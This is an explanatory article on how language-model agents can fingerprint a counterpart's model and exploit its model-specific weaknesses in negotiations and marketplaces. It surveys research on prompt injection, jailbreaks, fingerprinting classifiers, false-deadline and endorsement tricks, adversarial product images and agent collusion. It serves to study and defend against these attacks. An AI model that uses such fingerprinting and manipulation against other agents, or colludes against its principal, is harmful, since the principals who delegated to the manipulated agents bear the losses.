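# How language-model agents can exploit the known weaknesses of other models, and what this means for people who delegate to agents

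## The threat in outline

Language-model agents are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps. People and companies can give these agents work that involves dealing with outsiders, who may have agents of their own. One agent may be able to identify the model the other runs on and use that model's known weaknesses to manipulate it, in which case whoever sent the manipulated agent bears the loss.

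In a fictional example with invented figures, a furniture workshop with twelve employees needs 400 sheets of birch plywood. The owner gives a purchasing agent a delivery date and a ceiling of €52 a sheet, and has it negotiate by message with a timber supplier's agent. Honest bargaining would end at about €46. But the supplier's agent works out which model it is dealing with from the wording of the first few messages. That model holds firm against flattery and threats but gives way to deadlines, so the supplier's agent falsely claims that another customer will take the whole stock at noon. The purchasing agent agrees to €51. The workshop pays €2,000 more than it had to, and the owner has no reason to suspect anything because the price is below the ceiling.

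### Agents and the people they act for

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model only produces text. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions, runs the model in a loop, and turns some of its text into action. In the workshop's case, the harness passes the model the owner's instructions and the supplier's latest message. The model writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a competitor's price list. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again. This repeats until there is a deal or the harness stops it.

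Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broader sense, which covers both and which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* also adopts, is more useful for questions of manipulation because both parts can change how a model responds to pressure. Any test of an agent tests the model and harness together, according to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots. Two firms can therefore run the same model in different harnesses and get agents of which one is easier to manipulate than the other.

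The workshop is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or company an agent acts for. The supplier's agent is the purchasing agent's counterpart, the agent on the other side of the interaction. A principal cares about the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome from the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did. In its example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For the workshop, the outcome is a contract at €51, however sensible the messages that led to it look. Mistakes can also compound over many steps. A purchasing agent that accepts the noon deadline in its third message will probably skip the competitor's price list in its fourth.

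### How one agent can manipulate another

Manipulating an agent here means using false or misleading input, rather than a better offer, to get it to do something its principal would not want. Researchers have common names for two of the several ways to do this.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to comply anyway by disguising the request, for example as a scene in a novel.

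A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in material an agent reads, to divert it from its principal's task. It works because a language model receives the owner's instructions, the supplier's messages and the contents of any document the agent opens all as text. If the supplier's price list contains an instruction in white type to disregard the budget, the model may follow it as though the owner had written it. An attacker can combine a prompt injection with a jailbreak, which defeats limits that the developer set rather than displacing the principal's task.

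The false deadline in the plywood case is an old sales trick. It involves no forbidden request or hidden command, and the purchasing agent fails simply by believing it.

Any of these methods can be generic or targeted. Manipulation is generic when the attacker chooses it without knowing which model it faces, and targeted when the attacker chooses it for the model it believes it faces, even if wrongly. Targeting makes sense only where there are model-specific weaknesses, which are tendencies to fail under some manipulation that affect one model more than others.

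Suppose that a standard mix of sales tricks would have moved the purchasing agent from €46 to €48 a sheet. Manipulation in general then accounts for €2 of the €5 a sheet that the workshop lost, and knowledge of the model accounts for the other €3, or €1,200 on the whole order. Only this €1,200 measures the threat discussed here. An experiment showing that agents fall for tricks does not establish that knowing which model they run on makes a difference.

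### Where the idea comes from

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the wider class of dangers and sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate and nobody outside the group wants them to, as competing sellers might. The report also identifies seven risk factors, or conditions that can cause these failures.

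The plywood case belongs with what Hammond and colleagues call failures from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities", which they treat among the risk factors. It does not fit neatly under any of the three failures. Conflict, as they define it, requires an outcome that could improve for one party without getting worse for another, and a cheaper sheet of plywood is worse for the supplier. One risk factor is information asymmetry, where one side knows something relevant that the other does not; they point out that agents acting for different people may have reason to deceive each other. Another is multi-agent security. They describe agents as "vulnerable extensions of their principals" because an attack on an agent can extract the principal's private information or get the agent to act in ways the principal would object to. They also raise the possibility that a vast number of seemingly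 diverse agents will run on a handful of leading models. In that case, a supplier who learned one model's weakness could use it on many customers.

Four months later, *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) named the ability that targeting depends on. Interlocutor awareness is a model's ability to tell which model it is interacting with and to adapt to it. The paper compares it with situational awareness, a model's ability to recognize its own identity and circumstances, which researchers had studied far more. In the opening example, Model A tries to extract confidential information from Model B, and may exploit weaknesses specific to B if it knows which model B is. The paper later notes that a model's identity can correlate with its weaknesses, and that the risk grows as companies and individuals delegate more responsibilities to agents.

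The ability to recognize another model and adapt to it is useful as well as dangerous. Of the paper's three case studies, the first is cooperative: a model explains mathematics problems to another model whose name it may or may not know. In the second, a model tailors its answers to the preferences of a known judge. Only the third concerns jailbreaks. A supplier's agent that recognized its counterpart could similarly lay out its quotation in the form that model reads most reliably. Choi and colleagues close by asking whether models should keep their individual characteristics or whether developers should standardize them so that no one can tell the models apart. Standardization would lose a lot for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small.

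### Three neighbouring threats

A hostile agent may use the same techniques as a person who jailbreaks a chatbot, but the user's role is different. The person jailbreaking a chatbot is its user and gets the forbidden output they wanted, while any harm falls on somebody else. In an attack by a hostile agent, the harm falls on the workshop's owner, who asked for nothing forbidden and takes no part in the exchange. This difference affects how far evidence from jailbreaks applies to attacks between agents. Choi and colleagues tested their safety threat with jailbreaks, but a model that reliably refuses to give weapons instructions may still act on a made-up deadline.

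Sometimes a supplier's agent will win because it runs on the better model. It may keep closer track of earlier offers, or judge more accurately when to wait. Researchers call a difference in general ability between two models that face each other a capability gap. An agent with this advantage would do well against any weaker counterpart without knowing its name, so hiding the name would not get the workshop a better price. To separate the effect of ability from the effect of knowing the name, researchers can run the same negotiation many times with the same pair of agents, telling the supplier's agent in half of the runs which model it faces. The difference in average price between the halves is the effect of disclosing the identity, provided that the agent does not guess it in the other half. Choi and colleagues based their case studies on this kind of comparison.

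Agents can also cooperate with each other against their principals. Suppose that the workshop and the supplier both rate their agents by how quickly they close deals. The two agents might then routinely agree at once on a price just under the ceiling. The workshop overpays, as before, but now its own agent is taking part, and training that agent to resist pressure would not help because nobody is pressuring it. Hammond and colleagues classify this as collusion, a category that also includes pricing programs whose owners profit at consumers' expense. Being near copies can also help agents collude, since each has some reason to expect the other to choose as it does.

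### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about targeted manipulation, and for hiding models as an answer to it, comes down to five claims:

1. An agent can learn which model its counterpart runs on.
2. Models differ in their weaknesses, and attackers can know which model has which.
3. An attacker with this knowledge manipulates more successfully than one without it.
4. Delegation passes the damage from the agent to its principal.
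5. Hiding which model an agent runs on reduces the damage.

Each of these conditions can fail separately. The first, that an agent can identify the other model, may hold only roughly. A supplier's agent might recognize the model family (a developer's line of models, such as GPT, Claude or Llama) when the weakness belongs to a single version within it. The second condition combines two claims, and either could be false. Models might all share the same weaknesses, in which case identifying one would not help, or they might differ in ways that nobody outside the developer has mapped and that the next update removes. An agent need not rely on its own training to learn about these weaknesses, though. Choi and colleagues note that models with online search can look up the characteristics of a newer model.

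The third premise does not follow from the first two. If the supplier's agent can try flattery, then a threat, then a deadline, and loses nothing when a trick fails, it will find the weak spot without knowing any names. Knowledge is worth most where attempts are few or where a failed one puts the other side on guard. A wrong identification can even leave the attacker worse off than no identification at all. Let *p* be the chance that the attacker identifies the model correctly, *a* the success rate of manipulation chosen for the right model, *b* its success rate when chosen for the wrong one, and *g* the success rate of generic manipulation. An attacker that always acts on its guess gains by targeting only if

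*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *g*.

With illustrative rates of 50% for *a*, 20% for *b* and 30% for *g*, the guess has to be right more than one time in three. The first premise concerns the size of *p*, the second the gap between *a* and *b*, and the third whether the left side exceeds the right in practice. If the same tricks work equally often on every model, *a*, *b* and *g* are equal, and the attacker gains nothing even from identifying the model perfectly.

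The fourth premise depends on how much the principal has delegated to the agent. The principal may catch the false deadline if they read the messages and approve each contract, but will not if they let the agent sign and pay. The law might also move some of the loss back to the supplier.

The fifth premise concerns a remedy, so it can be false even if the threat is real. Removing the model's name from the messages protects no one if the supplier's agent recognizes the model from its writing style. The fifth premise also depends on the third, because hiding the model can save the workshop at most the extra amount it loses when the supplier's agent knows which model it uses. In the plywood case, that is €1,200 of the €2,000. If generic pressure would have worked just as well, hiding the model would save nothing.

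## How an agent can learn which model it faces

In the plywood case, the supplier's agent recognized its counterpart's model from a few messages. Someone might instead have told it the model's name, or its operator might have given it a classifier, a program trained on examples from known models to identify which one produced a new text or action. Reported success ranges from no better than chance, when language models guess which exact model wrote a text, to more than 95%, when a trained classifier is applied to a model's replies.

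### Being told

In the simplest case, people tell the agent which model it faces. If the supplier's staff have read on the workshop's website which assistant the workshop uses, they can write its name into their agent's instructions, much as Choi and colleagues did in their case studies.

Names also leak through the software that connects agents. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, the connecting program sends the server its name and version number. That name can reveal the harness. For example, one agent was identified as "openclaw-agent" because it ran in a harness called OpenClaw. This information does not normally include the model, but a server can request it.

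In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents say which model they are when asked. They wanted a company under attack to be able to tell which model drives the attacking agent, so they built decoy servers that seemed to hold passwords and keys. To get in, an agent had to fill in a field for its model's name, which looked like a routine part of the connection. Across 15 models, agents gave some name in 95% of runs and their true name, at some point, in 89%.

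The agents also gave a false name in 32% of runs, usually that of a retired model. At least once, 13 of the 15 models falsely claimed to be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore listed the stock false names and took the first plausible name that was not on the list. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

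A supplier could copy the method by requiring the purchasing agent to fill in a "model" field, supposedly for compatibility, before giving a quote. Pasquini and colleagues got the true model name in 14 of 15 runs with a required field. When they replaced the field with a prompt injection that told the agent to report its model, the agents recognized the trick, and none of the 30 runs produced the true name.

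Asking the other agent outright is also unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave the wrong answer to questions like "what model are you?" Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B claimed to come from DeepMind. Most of the 14 were small open models, and they had not been told to lie, though an owner can tell an agent to do so.

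### Guessing from the conversation

An agent that isn't told which model it faces can look for clues in what the other model writes. Choi and colleagues tested how well language models can identify a model this way unaided. The nine target models were two each from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama families and one from Mistral. The targets responded to 100 items from each of six datasets. Competition mathematics and Python programming were meant to bring out a model's reasoning, news summaries and general chat to bring out its style, and questions about elections and moral dilemmas to bring out its preferences.

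Another model, the identifier, then received one question, one answer, and instructions on what to look for, such as how a solution breaks the problem into steps. It chose among the five families and a sixth option, "Cannot Identify". In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had summarized a news report about a protest. DeepSeek R1 correctly attributed the summary to Claude, citing formal phrases such as "The document notes that". Llama 3.3 attributed the same summary to Llama, which it described as known for concise and formal summaries.

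The researchers scored the guesses by F1, a measure that combines two others. For the GPT family, precision is the share of "GPT" answers that are right, and recall is the share of GPT's texts that get the answer "GPT". F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. If an identifier answers "GPT" 50 times and is right 20 times, its precision is 20/50, or 0.4. If there were 40 GPT texts in all, its recall is 20/40, or 0.5, and its F1 is 0.44.

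On all six datasets, identifiers were best at recognizing texts from their own model family, and many recognized more than 90% of them. They did poorly on other families, with the partial exception of GPT. Choi and colleagues suggest that GPT is an exception because so much of its output is in other models' training data.

### Do models really recognize their own family?

The GPT family's F1 score on mathematics was 0.37, which an identifier could nearly match without reading the texts. A GPT model that always answered "GPT" would catch every GPT text, so its recall would be 1. Two of the nine targets were GPT models, so if each target contributed the same number of answers, precision would be 2/9 and F1 would be 0.36. If the five families had been equally common, precision would have been 0.2 and F1 0.33. The number of answer options doesn't affect these figures, because an identifier that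 always gives the same answer never uses the others.

Accuracy of over 90% on one's own family is no better as evidence, since the same fixed answer would score 100%.

Models sometimes favour the option labelled A whatever it stands for, so Choi and colleagues shuffled the options for four identifiers and found that the scores hardly changed. This rules out a preference for a letter, but the identifiers could still favour a particular model name. The table gives the F1 scores from the shuffled run, with a row calculated for an identifier that always answers "GPT".

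| Identifier | GPT texts | Claude texts | DeepSeek texts | Llama texts | Mistral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Claude models | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Always answers "GPT" | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The GPT models' results are almost indistinguishable from those of an identifier that always gives the same answer. An identifier that tossed a coin between "GPT" and "Claude" would score about 0.31 on each family. The Claude models beat that score on both families and also identify some of Mistral's texts. So at least some models can detect evidence of which model wrote a text, but models' strong scores on their own family are mostly what a habit of naming that family would produce.

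In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to name GPT or Claude models when guessing which model wrote a text. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 100 texts each at two lengths, and then asked every model which of the ten had written each text. The guesses were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, and six of the ten models never named themselves.

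The models also answered a simpler question, whether they had written the text themselves. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, even though longer texts should offer more clues. Their written reasoning suggests an explanation, since they tended to attribute good writing to the model families they rated as the best. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out the option "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released yet.

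This fits an older result from *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could pick out their own answers to "security questions" that models had written. The ten models showed no consistent self-recognition and seemed to choose whichever answer they thought best. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one model questions an agent, which may be an impostor told to imitate it, and must decide whether the two are of the same type. This test would catch a model that habitually claims everything as its own, because that model would answer "same" for every impostor.

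### What helps a model guess

Choi and colleagues also found that the identifier named the right family 33.8% of the time when the target came out before the identifier's training data ended. For later targets, whose style the identifier could hardly have learned in training, the figure was 14.9%. That is below the 17% expected from picking among the six options at random, although some of the misses may be answers of "Cannot Identify" rather than wrong guesses.

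The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. By the dates the paper lists, the two Llama identifiers and GPT-4o-mini had no targets from before their cutoffs, so the 33.8% comes from a different and mostly newer set of identifiers than the 14.9%. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the few older targets, and an identifier that tends to answer "GPT" would get it right without recognizing it.

Models built for step-by-step reasoning were slightly better at recognizing other families, scoring 2 to 6.5 percentage points higher than less capable models from their own family. The newest models in these guessing studies are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

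Exact versions were much harder to identify than model families. Choi and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the precise model behind a set of programming answers, using only models that predated its training cutoff. It correctly identified GPT-4o-mini 26% of the time and the Mistral model 13% of the time, but never identified Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Haiku. This matters if a weakness is specific to one version.

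An agent in a negotiation can study more than one message. In a separate test, identifiers chatted with a target for up to three turns, without asking directly who it was, and guessed after each turn. Most improved as the conversation went on, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. The researchers reported part of this test as pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* conversations ends in a correct guess. This measure overstates how well an attacker could identify its target. A model that is right in 4 of 20 conversations has a pass@5 of 72%, but an attacker with five guesses does not know which of them is correct, so the 20% accuracy is the relevant figure for choosing a trick.

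### Fingerprinting by asking questions

Fingerprinting means identifying the model behind a system from its words, actions or timing, usually with a trained classifier. Despite the poor guesses above, a model's replies can contain enough clues to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues, in which a classifier used only the text of replies to distinguish between five developers' models with 97% accuracy. Much of the difference was in word choice.

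In active fingerprinting, the attacker chooses what to ask and reads the replies. LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented in 2024, is the standard early example. They borrowed the idea from network security, where an attacker sends odd packets to a computer and infers its operating system from the response. Their method works as follows:

1. The attacker sends eight fixed questions to the application, for example when the model was last updated or how large its training set is.
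2. The software pairs each question with its reply and turns the pairs into lists of numbers.
3. A trained network compares the result with what it has learned about each known model, and outputs the most likely version.

A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and however random its replies. Even a false answer, such as a made-up training-set size, is useful if each model makes up a different one. Questions that reveal little by themselves can still help in combination, because some separate only a particular pair of models. With eight questions, LLMmap identified the right version out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

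Fixed questions have done worse in later tests. An application with a long system prompt may answer in a way that reflects the prompt more than the model, and a medical assistant may refuse to discuss its training data. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore has a language model write questions on the application's own subject. It puts these questions to the application and to a pool of candidate models, then has the candidates continue the application's replies and answer follow-up questions about them. It picks the candidate whose text matches best. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidates, this method was right 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the baseline.

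This approach would suit the supplier's agent better than LLMmap's, because a question about training data would look strange in a negotiation over plywood. The supplier's agent could ask how the workshop weighs an earlier delivery against a lower price without seeming odd, and the purchasing agent would probably answer at length.

Companies often adapt a model before they use it, by training it further on their own data or compressing it to run more cheaply. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether *LLMmap* could trace such altered models back to their parents, and it ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22. Questions designed for a particular base model can work better. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), Hu, Jiang and colleagues optimized questions for each of five base models and could still recognize most of about 700 altered copies, with few false alarms.

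### Fingerprinting by watching

In passive fingerprinting, the attacker observes the agent without choosing its tasks. The attacker may see only clicks or requests arriving at a server, not the model's replies.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, showed that a website can identify the model behind a browsing agent in this way. They had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, using four sets of tasks. A small script in the page recorded every click, scroll, key press and change of page, and when it happened. The researchers condensed each visit into 41 numbers, such as the average pause between actions and how widely the clicks were spread over the screen, and trained a classifier on visits from known models. Given the same numbers for a new visit, the classifier picks the most likely model.

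The highest F1 score was 0.96, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of tasks. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Timing was the most useful signal, as the models differed more in how long they paused before acting than in what they did. Average F1 rose from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.72 after a hundred, so a site might not be able to identify a model until well into its visit.

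These fingerprints depend heavily on the harness. When the researchers trained a classifier on six of the models' visits through one harness and tested it on visits through another, F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, around the chance level of 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Changing the website also lowered F1, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia visits scored 0.30 on Amazon. A timber supplier with a web shop would therefore have to collect visits on its own site, through every harness its customers are likely to use. That takes work but is manageable. The researchers' whole data collection took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the commercial models, and retraining the classifier takes seconds.

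Identifying a model by its writing style loses much less accuracy when the harness changes. The decoy servers in *Say Shibboleth* also made agents write short texts, such as a record of a planned change or a note on how to undo it, before releasing anything. Pasquini and colleagues cut these texts into fragments of two to five characters, gave more weight to fragments found in fewer texts, and compared the resulting profile with a stored average for each model. On a harness that was not used to build the classifier, accuracy fell by only three or four points.

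Style alone, however, identified the right model out of 15 in only 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the server and on how closely the test resembled the training data. In a smaller test, with six of the models and a single familiar task, it was right 81% of the time. The paper's main figure of 90% to 92% comes from using the name an agent declares if it is plausible, and style only if there is no plausible name. Declared names alone were right in 84% to 90% of runs, so most of that accuracy comes from agents readily identifying themselves.

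The same researchers could also identify the harness. Harnesses differ in how long they wait for a response, so one of the researchers' servers left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the harness stopped waiting. Using this and similar tests, they correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. A supplier could use such a test to choose among several click-and-timing classifiers, although neither team tried combining the two methods.

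### Models that the attacker has not seen before

Most of these figures come from closed-set identification, in which the attacker assumes that the model is on its list of candidates. A closed-set classifier always picks a model from the list, so if the workshop has switched to one that came out last week and isn't on the list yet, the answer will be wrong. An open-set classifier can also answer that the model is not on the list.

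Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one of their 14 models at a time, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested whether it could tell the missing model's visits from the others. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier rates a random visit by the unknown model as less familiar than a random visit by a known one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier had examples of it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets.

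That last result shows why new models are hard to identify. A classifier learns what separates the models in its training data, and a new model may differ from all of them in a way that didn't help tell them apart. If it behaves much like an older model, such as its predecessor, the classifier will mistake it for that one. Identification also gets harder as the list of candidates grows, even when the list is complete. On one set of tasks, average F1 fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with fourteen.

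An agent may be able to identify a new publicly available model soon after its release. The second version of LLMmap stores a numerical signature for each model instead of learning a fixed list, so its user can add a new model from samples of its output without retraining. The style classifier in *Say Shibboleth* works in the same way and needs only a few recorded sessions. Anyone who can buy access to a new model can collect these samples or sessions on the day it comes out. An attacker can't do this with a model that a company has trained privately.

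Identifying a model by its declared name requires no examples of that model. In a small trial on the open internet, Pasquini and colleagues identified an attacker running DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness made by DeepSeek, though their experiments had included neither the model nor the harness.

### How good is good enough?

With the illustrative success rates used earlier for the plywood case, targeting works better than generic tricks only if the supplier's agent identifies the model correctly more than one time in three. The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that an unaided agent trying to name the exact model would fall well short of this. If knowing the family is enough, an unaided agent is roughly at the threshold for older models and far below it for new ones. A classifier that reads the purchasing agent's messages would usually clear the threshold, and a form with a required field for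 the model's name would clear it easily. The studies used different models and lists of different lengths, so small differences between their figures mean little, but these gaps are large.

Web search probably helps an unaided agent, though Choi and colleagues raise the possibility without testing it. A search could correct errors like GPT-5's belief that GPT-5 did not exist, and find descriptions of how newer models write. It might help most by finding a press release or job advertisement in which the workshop's software provider names the model it uses, because then the agent would not have to guess.

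An agent also doesn't need an expert operator to use a classifier. LLMmap, *Known By Their Actions* and *Say Shibboleth* all have public code, and LLMmap needs only eight replies from its target. An agent that can run programs could plausibly install such a tool itself and use it between two messages.

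## Weaknesses that belong to one model, and what it is worth to know them

Knowing which model the purchasing agent runs on helps the supplier's agent only if that model requires a different trick from other models and the supplier's agent can find out which trick. Some manipulations work on only some models, but many work on most models, and an attacker who has one of these gains little from knowing which model the target runs on.

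### When a difference is useful

Some weaknesses affect all models to a similar degree, and an attacker can exploit these without knowing which model it is targeting.

One model can also be more vulnerable than another even though the same trick works best on both. Suppose that false deadlines work on model A 60% of the time and on model B 30%, while flattery works on A 40% of the time and on B 10%. A is more vulnerable to both, but the false deadline is the better choice against either model. Knowing the model's name would help the supplier's agent estimate its chance of success, and perhaps decide that B is not worth the trouble. It would change what the agent writes only if one trick worked best on A and another on B.

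### The value of identity

The value of identity is the extra success an attacker gets from choosing its manipulation after learning the model rather than before. Let *s*(*t*, *m*) be the success rate of manipulation *t* on model *m*, and *p*(*m*) the chance that the counterpart runs on *m*. Then

*V* = Σₘ *p*(*m*) × maxₜ *s*(*t*, *m*) − maxₜ Σₘ *p*(*m*) × *s*(*t*, *m*).

The first term takes the success rate of the best manipulation for each model and averages these rates over the models. The second is the highest average success rate that any single manipulation achieves across the models. *V* is never negative, because an attacker who knows the model's name can always ignore it.

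In an invented example, the counterpart is equally likely to run on A or B, and the attacker has two manipulations, *x* and *y*.

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| *y* | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Better of the two for each model | 60% | 50% | 55% |

A blind attacker succeeds 35% of the time whichever it picks, and an informed one succeeds 55% of the time, so knowing the model's name raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. If *x* had worked on B 50% of the time and *y* only 10%, *x* would have been best against both models. Blind and informed attackers would then both succeed 55% of the time, and knowing the name would not help.

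An attacker that identifies the model wrongly uses *y* on A or *x* on B, which works 15% of the time on average. If the guess is right with probability *q*, the success rate in percent is

55*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 15 + 40*q*.

This exceeds the blind attacker's 35% once *q* is above one half. At 90% accuracy, the attacker succeeds 51% of the time.

The result changes if the attacker can try both manipulations. Suppose the second works as often after a failure as it would have worked alone. Both fail on A with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and on B with probability 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The attacker therefore succeeds on 68% of A's and 55% of B's, an average of 61.5%, whichever manipulation it tries first. Knowing which model it faces doesn't raise this success rate, but it reduces the average number of attempts from 1.65 to 1.45.

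If the first failure always ends the negotiation, however, the name is worth the full 20 points again.

### How much models differ in practice

The clearest reversals come from shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents buy one of eight products displayed in two rows of four in a mock online shop. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each. All three models preferred the top row, but they preferred different columns. The table shows the chance that each model buys a product from each position in the top row when all eight products are otherwise identical, calculated from the paper's published coefficients.

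| Place in the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Second | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Third | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |

If the three models are equally common among customers, a seller who uses one place for all of them does best with the top left corner, where 20.7% of customers buy. Choosing the best place for each model would raise that to 28.2%. Knowing the customer's model therefore adds 7.5 percentage points, almost half of the informed choice's gain over an average place, where 12.5% buy. If wrong guesses are split evenly between the other two models, the seller has to guess the model correctly about half the time to do better than always using the top left corner.

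The shop, rather than the seller, decides a product's place on the page, and this involves no false input, so it is not strictly manipulation. A false endorsement would be manipulation, and in the same experiment all three models responded to an endorsement. A label marking a product as the shop's overall pick raised its chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The size of the effect varies, but a dishonest shop would want the label whichever agent was visiting. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a larger study of 17 models, found a similar shared tendency, with a higher rating raising a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of them.

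*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) comes close to directly measuring the value of knowing which model an agent runs on. In its scenario, a seller alters its own product photo to draw a shopping agent's attention to that product. The change is so slight that a human shopper would at most think the image was poor. To compute the change, the seller needs a copy of the model's internal parameters, which are public for open-weight models.

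Seip and Hein compared images built for one model with an image built for three. Agents that act without writing out their reasoning bought the product in 86% of trials on average with the model-specific images, 71% with the joint image, and about 21% with an unaltered photo. Knowing which of the three models the agent runs on therefore adds about 15 percentage points, or about a quarter of the total effect. A seller without that knowledge would still do very well with the joint image. But the joint image had little effect on two commercial models it was not built for, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, so the attacker needs at least a short list that includes the right model.

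In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which a firm changes how market information reaches a rival's pricing agent. The firm may reformat the prices, reorder the list of firms, or add a sentence of commentary. None of these edits includes an instruction, and the commentary should make no difference because the agent already has the figures that determine demand.

The outcome measure is an index of the firms' average profit, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the level that would maximize their joint profit. An edit's impact is the absolute change in this index. A gloomy remark about demand had an impact of 3.69 on Gemma-2 9B, 2.76 on Llama-3.1 8B, 2.70 on Mistral-7B and 0.72 on Qwen-2.5 7B. Within the Qwen family, the impact rose to 1.39 at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 0.45 at 32 billion and 0.35 at 72 billion. The impact on the 70-billion-parameter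 Llama was still 1.88. A supplier could not infer from a model's size how much such a remark would affect it.

Knowing which model one is dealing with may help little, even when models differ this much in susceptibility. For these four small models, Lee and Park also report the impact of a reassuring remark and of prices written out as words. The gloomy remark had the largest impact on every model except Qwen, which reacted most to prices in words. Using the gloomy remark on all four gives an average impact of 2.47, and choosing the most effective of the three edits for each model raises the average by 6%, to 2.62.

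Such estimates could be too high or too low. Each condition had only five runs, and picking the highest of several noisy results for each model exaggerates the gain from choosing a manipulation to suit the model. But testing more manipulations might reveal some that work unusually well on one model, which would make the gain larger. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier in simulated markets.

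### Resistant models and the first offer

The same distinction helps in interpreting the results of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market where assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers from agents that represented businesses. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The paper lists six strategies, one of which is an honest control. The other five are false credentials, invented popularity, fear about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger prompt injection.

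Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly resistant, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all payments to the manipulative business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that made false claims about their credentials or popularity.

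The models differ mostly in how resistant they are overall. On these results, the stronger injection would be a reasonable first choice against any model that can be manipulated. Knowing a model's name would help an attacker choose targets and avoid wasting effort on Sonnet, but it would seldom change the method of attack.

Bansal and colleagues also found a weakness that every model shared. Assistant agents tended to accept the first proposal they received instead of waiting to compare it with others. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulative text, showed one of the strongest preferences for the first proposal, choosing it every time in some conditions. A business could exploit this weakness in any of the models by answering faster than its competitors.

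### Manipulations that carry over

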